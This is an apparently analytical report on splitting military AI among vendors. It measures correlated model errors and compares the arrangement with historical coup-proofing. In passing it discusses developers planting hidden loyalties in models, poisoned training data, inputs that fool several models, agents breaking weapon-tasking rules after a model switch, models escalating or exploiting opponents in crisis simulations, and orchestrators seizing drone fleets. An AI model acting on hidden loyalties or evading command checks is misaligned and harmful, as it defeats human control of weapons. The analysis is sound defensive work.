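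Mixing models helps in some other tasks. On formal logic questions, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that eight agents running on a mixture of models beat eight running on the best single model by up to 14.28 percentage points. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that the benefit depends on how the team settles on an answer. Across 42 tasks, a mixed team did much better than a single-model team when a judge picked the best answer, but no better under a majority vote. When the researchers merged the answers, the result lost to a single model's answer more than 80 per cent of the time.

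A planning cell in which three models each propose a course of action and an officer chooses one resembles the favourable case. Drones that run three firms' software and must strike together are closer to the survival game. Mixing vendors therefore probably causes fewer interoperability problems in staff work than when an orchestrator coordinates the models.

Using several vendors also gives operators more kinds of failure to recognise. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that agent teams fail in different ways depending on the model they run on, and that faulty runs often finish without an error message. An officer who has learned how one vendor's agents fail may miss the signs in another's.

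### Moving prompts and agents to another model

Moving a prompt to another model can change many individual answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, borrowed prompts barely changed the average but changed nearly one answer in ten, or about 38 on a 400-question test. Models got some questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly, and improved on others. A tester who compared only the averages would approve a system that now gives different answers about particular targets.

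How well a prompt transfers also depends on which part of it engineers tuned. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts on one of Alibaba's Qwen models to untangle overlapping conversations in a chat room, a problem that operations centres also face, and then used them unchanged on Google's Gemma. The tuned task instructions mostly still helped. The tuned chat layouts had consistently helped Qwen, but they mostly made Gemma perform worse than it did with the original prompt. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) also found partial transfer from DeepSeek's model to Meta's and OpenAI's. The gains were usually smaller, and in a few cases the tuned prompt did worse than the untuned one. An army changing vendors might therefore need to retune its formats more than its written instructions. Tuning software can do much of that automatically, so testing and approval may account for more of the time Palantir spent rebuilding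 Maven's workflows than prompts do.

Changing the model can also affect how reliably an agent follows its rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) ran the same agent on three models in turn and measured how often it kept to its rules under pressure. The agent complied 97.1 per cent of the time on Gemma and 93.8 per cent on GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. This 3.3-point difference (margin of error 0.7 to 6.2) means that violations roughly doubled, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. For an agent that must not task a weapon without approval, the number of violations matters more than the compliance rate.

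### Separately written programs

Engineers studied independence in ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per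 cent of the time. But the number of inputs on which several programs failed together was substantially higher than if the failures had been independent, and some inputs made eight programs fail at once. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding products running 23 models, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The specification called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs made the same mistake of computing the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. In 158 pairs of programs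 from different coding products, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program but left many of the shared ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share fell below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs, so using different models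 made failures somewhat more independent.

### Shared errors among language models

Researchers usually express the overlap between two models' mistakes as an error correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if knowing that one model is wrong reveals nothing about the other, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. If each model errs with probability p, the chance that both err on the same question is

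p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two systems each err on 10 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of questions. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.42, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.09, or 4.8 per cent. If the correlation is 1, both are wrong on 10 per cent, and the second system provides no check on the first.

Two studies from 2026 allow a comparison of models from the same developer with models from different ones. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers on two sets of questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better, a task like the cross-checking a command system might use. The last two columns apply the formula to systems that err 10 per cent of the time.

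| Test | ρ, same developer | ρ, different developers | Both wrong, same developer | Both wrong, different developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, judging answers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

Buying the second model from another company made little difference in any of the three tests. The strongest models' errors could overlap even more. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, each judged 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs correctly, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

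Correlated errors weaken the safeguard of asking two models and sending their disagreements to an analyst. If each model answered 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrongly and their errors were independent, the analyst would see 180 disagreements and 10 shared errors would go undetected. At a correlation of 0.42, the analyst would see 104 disagreements and 48 shared errors would go undetected. The second model would still expose about half of the first model's errors, but a planner who assumed independence would expect it to expose nine in ten.

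Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), instead measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guesses. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a measure that includes the probability each model gives to every answer.

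An armed force will want the best model from each company, so it may buy the models whose mistakes overlap most. Adding more companies does not fully solve the problem. When Chen widened the pool to 67 models from 21 developers, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all would fail on 2.3 per cent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

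Forecasting is closer to intelligence work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are no longer current, and some questions may have leaked into their training data, although removing the suspect ones left the result almost unchanged. If the comparison holds, a staff that replaced three analysts with three vendors' models would lose much of the disagreement that exposes mistakes.

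A buyer can get more independent judgments by choosing models that make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of small open ones. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so an analyst would have to examine roughly a third of all questions, mostly because the small model was wrong. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge than a checker from the same family. Pairing a model that tended to avoid definite verdicts with one that tended to give them worked better, but this finding is tentative because the experiment covered only six combinations.

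### Mistakes and loyalties

None of these experiments measured hidden loyalties. The case for using several developers rests on the hope that they would not all plant the same loyalty, and a correlation of 0.5 between models' exam mistakes is almost no evidence of whether they would. If one company trained its model to favour a particular party, there would be no reason to expect a rival's model to do the same. Comparing the two models' answers could still expose the loyalty, unless it affected only questions that the second model usually gets wrong.

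*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that build, defend and test software, describes different vendor labels as weak evidence that systems are independent. Developers train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. An outside attacker could plant text that several developers will train on, or find an input that fools one model and try it on the others. The three-fleet example assumed independence, which gave a plotter a 2.8 per cent chance of capturing at least two fleets. If captures were correlated at 0.42, the chance of capturing one particular pair would alone be 4.8 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual correlation for attacks on weapons.

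### What connection does to independence

Models that start out independent may become less so once they read each other's work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three such cases among agents estimating probabilities for prediction markets. In one, agents criticised each other's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned thin evidence from the earlier ones into a confident estimate without checking it. In the third, agents seeking consensus drifted to the midpoint. These individual cases show how independence can disappear, but not how often it does. The effect was milder in the maze experiment, where a weak model opened the conversation and the stronger o3 partly copied its loose way of describing the maze and stopped trying to establish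 the whole map.

Shared data has a similar effect. Suppose two models err independently on 10 per cent of accurate records, and both always err on false ones. If 2 per cent of the records in their common data layer are false, both models are wrong on 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent with clean data. A better model from a third company would not correct the errors caused by false records, because it would read the same records.

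Shared errors are also a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own developer.

A command system could avoid some of this by controlling when the models are connected. Each model would answer before receiving any other model's answer, and the software would record these first answers for an analyst to compare. At least one model would also need a source that did not pass through the common data layer, such as a drone's original image. This would take more computing and add some delay, and the separate source would need its own adapter. The models could still share information afterwards.

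### Military simulations

The experiments closest to military command compare vendors' models in simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put frontier models in charge of decisions in nuclear crises and found striking parallels with an earlier tournament of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. In that tournament, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. Such differences suggest that judgement varies somewhat between developers' models, even if the models make the same mistakes in exams.

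That variety is also a drawback in a unified force. Two neighbouring headquarters using different vendors' models could receive opposite advice about the same border incident, and a senior commander would have to know how each model tends to respond to interpret its recommendations. The models may also share a bias, which adding a second vendor would do little to protect against. The same paper cites one study in which several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and another in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

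A simulation's scoring criteria also limit what it can show about whether models are independent of each other. *WARBENCH* (2026) notes that tests of military language models mostly reward tactical success, such as enemy casualties or ground gained, and neglect legal and ethical limits. Two models could differ in tactics and still misunderstand the law in the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) addresses part of this gap by comparing off-the-shelf models on legal risk and moral harm in simulated conflicts.

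No published experiment appears to have given a command staff of officers models from several vendors, tested them against an enemy and with failing radios, and compared the result with a staff that used one vendor. A defence ministry could measure how often two vendors' models err on the same cases much more cheaply, by giving both models 1,000 old target reports with known correct answers. If each model erred on about 100 reports and both erred on about 10 of the same ones, their errors would be close to independent. If both erred on 48 of the same ones, the correlation would be about 0.42. The ministry would have to repeat the test with every new version because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns, an update to either model can change the correlation.

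## What history and cross-country statistics show about separated forces under military pressure

Rulers have often divided their armed forces to protect themselves from coups, and some of those forces later had to fight a foreign enemy. Political scientists have studied how well the division protected the rulers and how much it reduced the forces' fighting power. Their evidence is about soldiers, not software, but it comes from real coups and wars rather than laboratory tasks.

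In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), the standard account of how regimes prevent military coups, RAND analyst James Quinlivan found five measures in use in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect, built a second army beside the regular one, ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another, trained regular officers well, and spent heavily on all of it. Training helps prevent coups because a skilled officer knows how many units he would need to defeat the second army. He therefore has to recruit more conspirators, and each extra message between them gives the security agencies another chance to catch him.

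Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad took power, applied these methods and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. In June 1973, Iraq's ruling party learned the danger of having only one security chief when that chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government with a badly organised plot. The regime created more security agencies afterwards.

Several armed forces can also check one another. In 1984, while Asad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought other loyal units into the capital, and the two sides faced each other for about a month until Rifaat gave way. During the stand-off, the sheikhs of one religious group reportedly ordered their followers to leave Rifaat's brigades.

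Quinlivan picked three regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show whether coup-proofing saved them or whether they would have lasted anyway.

### Coups against divided forces

The political scientist Erica De Bruin also looked at failures. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, describes using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and press reports to list the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She recorded who supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed each force. This let her count forces outside military command, such as presidential guards and militarised police, as counterweights to the army.

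*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterweights. It also examined sixteen attempts and concluded that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, since members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to disband or demote them. The difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces mattered less.

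Counterweights did not make attempts rarer, however. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, creating a new one raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, probably because regular officers resented it. The two effects can cancel out. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2 per cent. If a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but resentment raises the chance of an attempt to 6 per cent, the risk is 1.8 per cent. At 7 per cent it is 2.1 per cent, and the ruler would have been safer without the guard. (All these figures except the success rate are invented.)

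New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars. A country that relied on rival drone fleets to stop a coup would face the same danger, because the fleets would protect it only if they were prepared to fight each other.

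Other researchers get different results, several of which Sudduth reviews in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (2016). In 2012, Jonathan Powell found fewer coup attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but no effect from the "effective number" of military organisations. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found in 2015 that attempts were rarest at a moderate level of division. They also found that division did not affect whether attempts succeeded, which conflicts with De Bruin's results. The studies measure division differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

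The effective number would also be useful in AI procurement. The usual formula squares each force's share of the total, adds the squares and divides 1 by the sum. Four equal forces count as 4, while an army with 80 per cent of the troops and a guard with 20 per cent count as about 1.5. In the earlier example, four firms each build a quarter of the drones and three of them use the same developer's model, so the effective number is 4 for builders and 1.6 for developers. A ministry could report both figures every year. But given Powell's result, a high number should not be treated as protection, because the formula does not measure whether the forces would oppose one another.

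### What division costs in battle

Quinlivan found that second armies often had very good units, with better weapons, higher pay and longer training than the regulars. The losses appeared when commanders had to combine forces. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new Soviet T-62 tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to its presidential guard and two reserve divisions, so the divisions that attacked first got none. The guard later lost much of its tank force in a single attack by two battalions. In 1990 Iraq's chief of staff learned only afterwards that the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's second army, had invaded Kuwait.

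These examples illustrate the costs of interoperability well because each force could fight, but nobody could reliably get the right one to the right place at the right time.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested the pattern across many countries in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*. They expected coup-proofing to weaken soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. They found that the more an attacker's coup-proofing exceeded the defender's, the more soldiers the attacker lost for each defender killed.

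Divided forces hurt a state least when its enemy's forces are also divided. Two equally divided armies might fight each other with no visible penalty, but either might do badly against a unified one. A country that split its military AI among several suppliers while a rival relied on one would therefore be at a disadvantage.

Casualties are an imperfect measure of fighting ability. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, notes that an army can lose few soldiers because it is skilled or because it surrendered at once, and many because its tactics are poor or because its troops refuse to surrender. Comparing the two sides' deaths helps somewhat, but an army that surrenders early can still have a favorable ratio.

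A bigger difficulty is that coup-proofing combines several measures. Sudduth's review lists promotion for loyalty, frequent rotation of commanders, bans on joint training, and spending on police and paramilitary forces at the army's expense. Rulers tend to adopt several of these together, so statistics on coup-proofing as a whole cannot show how much of the damage comes from having separate forces. Buying software from several companies makes coordination harder and diverts some money, but it doesn't require a ministry to promote incompetent officers, so only part of the historical penalty should apply.

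### Which regimes divide their forces

Rulers choose whether to divide their forces, and their reasons can distort all of these statistics. If rulers create new guards because they fear a coup, the guards will seem to cause coup attempts that were coming anyway. The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin accepts that her data cannot rule this out. Fearful rulers also tend to appoint loyal officers who fight badly, which makes dividing forces look more harmful in battle than it is.

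The bias may also run in the opposite direction. *Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* argues that leaders are less likely to weaken an army as the risk of a coup rises, because the army can threaten to overthrow them if they try. If so, the regimes that manage to divide their forces are the ones whose armies were already weak. Weak armies would probably fail at both coups and battles, so division would appear to cause both failures. De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and counterbalancing, which counts against this explanation of her results but doesn't rule it out for other studies.

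Timing probably also matters. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the danger that the army will retaliate against a ruler who divides it, and builds on research that treats the timing of the division as essential to success. A government buying autonomous weapons would find it easiest to require several suppliers before one supplier's products make up most of the force. No army would then be losing a position it already held, although an incumbent vendor might lobby against the rule.

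### Control that costs little

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that rulers can escape much of this trade-off, because some methods of political control do little harm to how well an army fights. Rulers can win officers' loyalty by indoctrinating them or paying them well, and units can still train together. In Nazi Germany, for example, Hitler made soldiers swear an oath to him personally and secretly gave large sums to senior commanders, while the army kept its demanding training and gave junior officers considerable freedom to act. These methods did not guarantee loyalty, and some of his officers tried to kill him in July 1944.

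Talmadge's comparison of North and South Vietnam supports Reiter's general point. The two states had equally large populations and similar levels of economic development, and both governments interfered heavily in their armies. The North's leaders intervened in ways that improved their army's fighting power, while the South's leaders mostly did the opposite. The South's leaders treated one unit, the 1st Division, better than the rest, and Talmadge found its performance in battle virtually indistinguishable from that of northern units. The amount of political control therefore mattered less than its form, especially whether it interfered with promotion, training, command and the flow of information.

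A ministry can use this comparison to sort its own safeguards by how much they hinder the units that use the system. Auditing a model before delivery, or checking that an order carries the right commander's key, hinders them little. A rule that keeps two headquarters from seeing each other's target reports damages the areas that Talmadge found most important. The less disruptive safeguards don't replace separation, though. Hitler's payments made generals less likely to rebel, but they would not have stopped a unit that rebelled anyway.

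### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with an army that Saddam Hussein had organised mainly to prevent coups. Bharadvaj and Woods, who apply Talmadge's framework to the war, describe Iraq in 1980 as having many internal security problems and few serious external threats. Saddam promoted officers mainly for loyalty, sometimes punished able ones, and restricted training and communication among commanders. The Republican Guard, then a single large brigade, stayed out of the invasion at first. When the army could not clear Khorramshahr, Saddam sent the brigade in, but he returned one unit to the capital to protect the regime.

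Most of the next six years were a bloody stalemate. Iran had three times Iraq's population and more wealth, but its war effort suffered because its leaders never successfully combined the old regular army with the new revolutionary one. In February 1986 Iranian troops captured the Faw peninsula, at Iraq's outlet to the sea, and Iraqi counterattacks failed to recover it.

*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) draws on captured Iraqi records and new histories of the Iran-Iraq War. It concludes that Saddam changed his policies on promotion, training, command and information as he came to see the foreign threat as more serious. Quinlivan describes a reported meeting on March 15, 1987, at which Saddam and his commanders considered that their defensive strategy might lose the war and decided to expand the Republican Guard into a force that could attack.

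The Guard grew from about seven brigades in 1986 to 28. Saddam could not fill them with people he trusted personally. His own tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis, some 16,000 people, and perhaps 2,300 of them were men aged 20 to 39, about enough for one brigade. The Guard therefore recruited from many communities, took competent officers and soldiers from the army, and drafted college students.

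| Control | Early in the war | After 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Loyalty came first | Competence counted for more, especially in the Guard |
| Training | Restricted | Large rehearsals for planned attacks |
| Command of operations | Saddam decided details | Generals had more freedom to plan and adjust |
| Information | Little sharing between commanders | More sharing, including between the Guard and the army |
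| Second army | One Guard brigade with its own chain of command | Kept, and greatly enlarged |
| Troops to protect the capital | A Guard unit sent back from the front | Kept |
| Rival security agencies | Several, watching officers and each other | Kept |

In April 1988 the Guard and the regular army retook Faw in less than two days, and they won several more battles before the ceasefire that August. It is hard to say how much the relaxed controls contributed, because the 1987 meeting also decided on more attacks with poison gas, the Guard had four times as many brigades, and Iran was exhausted. IDA (2015), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, credits the war's length and casualties with forcing both sides to learn, but finds military professionalism rarely evident on either. Talmadge considers alternative explanations and still attributes the improvement to Saddam's policies. Her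 strongest evidence is probably that Iraq fought badly in 1991 and 2003, after the perceived threats and practices had changed again.

The Iraqi case supports about half of the erosion argument, which predicts that commanders remove separations in a crisis because they slow operations. Fearing defeat, Saddam removed barriers to joint training and information sharing, the controls that hurt him most in battle. He kept the organisational separation that protected him from his own officers, leaving the Guard under its own chain of command and stationing troops near Baghdad.

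The relaxation gave Saddam a better army, but a guard of 28 brigades with recruits from all over the country was also less certain to protect him. After the 1991 war he formed another unit, the Special Republican Guard, to protect him from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

A long war may make such relaxation safer for a time. Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states, which close off many of the ways elites plot coups. A government could reasonably conclude that it should suspend some separations in wartime and restore them afterwards, but the finding concerns human plotters. War does not make a loyalty that a developer has hidden in a drone less dangerous, and it puts more of those drones in the field.

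### American information sharing after 2001

Saddam could change the rules by himself. The United States went through a similar cycle with public inquiries, laws and rival agencies, though the separations concerned information rather than command over troops.

Before September 11, 2001, the CIA and the FBI each held information about some of the hijackers that the other lacked. The 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004, blamed part of the failure to prevent the attacks on agencies sharing reports only with people who could show a need to know. It proposed a "need-to-share" culture in which each agency would keep its own database and let other agencies search it. Software would control access to individual pieces of data, so that entering the network did not open everything on it. Congress wrote much of this into law that December, ordering the president to create an "information sharing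 environment" for intelligence on terrorism.

The State Department shared diplomatic cables before the controls to protect them were in place. Users could reach its database through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret material, which served hundreds of thousands of people. In 2009 and 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning had permission to use the network and carried files out on a rewritable disc labelled as music. No monitoring system raised an alarm, and investigators found out because Manning told an online acquaintance, who reported it.

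Officials then restored some of the barriers. The State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet in November 2010. The Pentagon blocked most computers on the network from copying files to discs and drives, with exceptions for units that needed to. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies that use classified networks to appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing and safeguarding of classified information. He also ordered them to set up programs to detect insider threats. Agencies still shared much more than they had before the 2001 attacks.

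The new controls also had gaps. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's access at the National Security Agency, took a very large number of documents. The agency then began to require two people for some actions that an administrator had been able to take alone. Snowden's leak is probably the more important of the two for a military data layer, because an administrator can usually change data as well as copy it.

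In both countries, leaders relaxed controls soon after a visible failure, the loss of a peninsula in one and a terrorist attack in the other. They tightened controls after another visible shock or when an old fear returned. A hidden loyalty in a weapon might cause no visible harm until somebody used it, so a government that had connected its systems in a crisis might have no event to prompt it to separate them again.

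The American case is weak evidence about coups, because nobody gained control of a unit through SIPRNet and the leak harmed secrecy rather than the chain of command. But it is good evidence about what engineers build first under pressure. They connected the databases within a few years, while fine control over each piece of data was still a goal for the Army's new command system in October 2025.

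### Soldiers and software

These cases differ from a force with several AI vendors mainly in why separated forces resist. A presidential guard has careers to protect, and some of Rifaat's men had a sheikh to order them home, but a drone has neither. Three vendors' fleets would balance one another only if the officers commanding them had their own reasons to refuse a plotter. The 2025 proposal for several AI providers therefore depends on those officers as much as on the number of companies.

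Machines also remove the limit that forced Saddam to recruit from outside his own circle. Quinlivan calculated that a group must number more than 70,000 to supply a division with 10,000 men of military age, even if every such man serves. A leader with obedient drones could field a comparable force with a few hundred loyal technicians. Past rulers had to include people whose loyalty they doubted, and those people could refuse orders, desert or reveal plans. A government that replaced them with software would have to deliberately recreate that check, for example by requiring several officers to sign each large order.

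Software can also be reorganized faster than troops. More than a year passed between the 1987 meeting and the recapture of Faw, because recruits had to train and commanders had to learn to work together. A vendor's fleet that already has an adapter to a common orchestrator could start taking the orchestrator's orders as soon as an administrator changed the permissions. That speed would help an army in a crisis, but it would also leave judges, legislators and journalists less time to object. Disconnection can be quick as well, as the State Department's database shows. Disconnecting the database stopped further copying but did not recover the cables already taken, and cutting off a disloyal orchestrator would likewise not undo any orders that drones had already carried out.

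Some of this friction could be built into hardware. If engineers had to install a physical part in each drone before another firm's orchestrator could command it, merging three fleets would take weeks and many people would know about it. Commanders would object to the delay, since they might not have that much time in a sudden war.

The historical evidence covers the second threat, a leader who misuses lawful command, much less well than the first. Rulers built the second armies in these studies to protect themselves from their officers. De Bruin's book covers only traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It leaves out self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power. A leader who chose as Saddam did would have the least reason to keep a separation that limits his own control.
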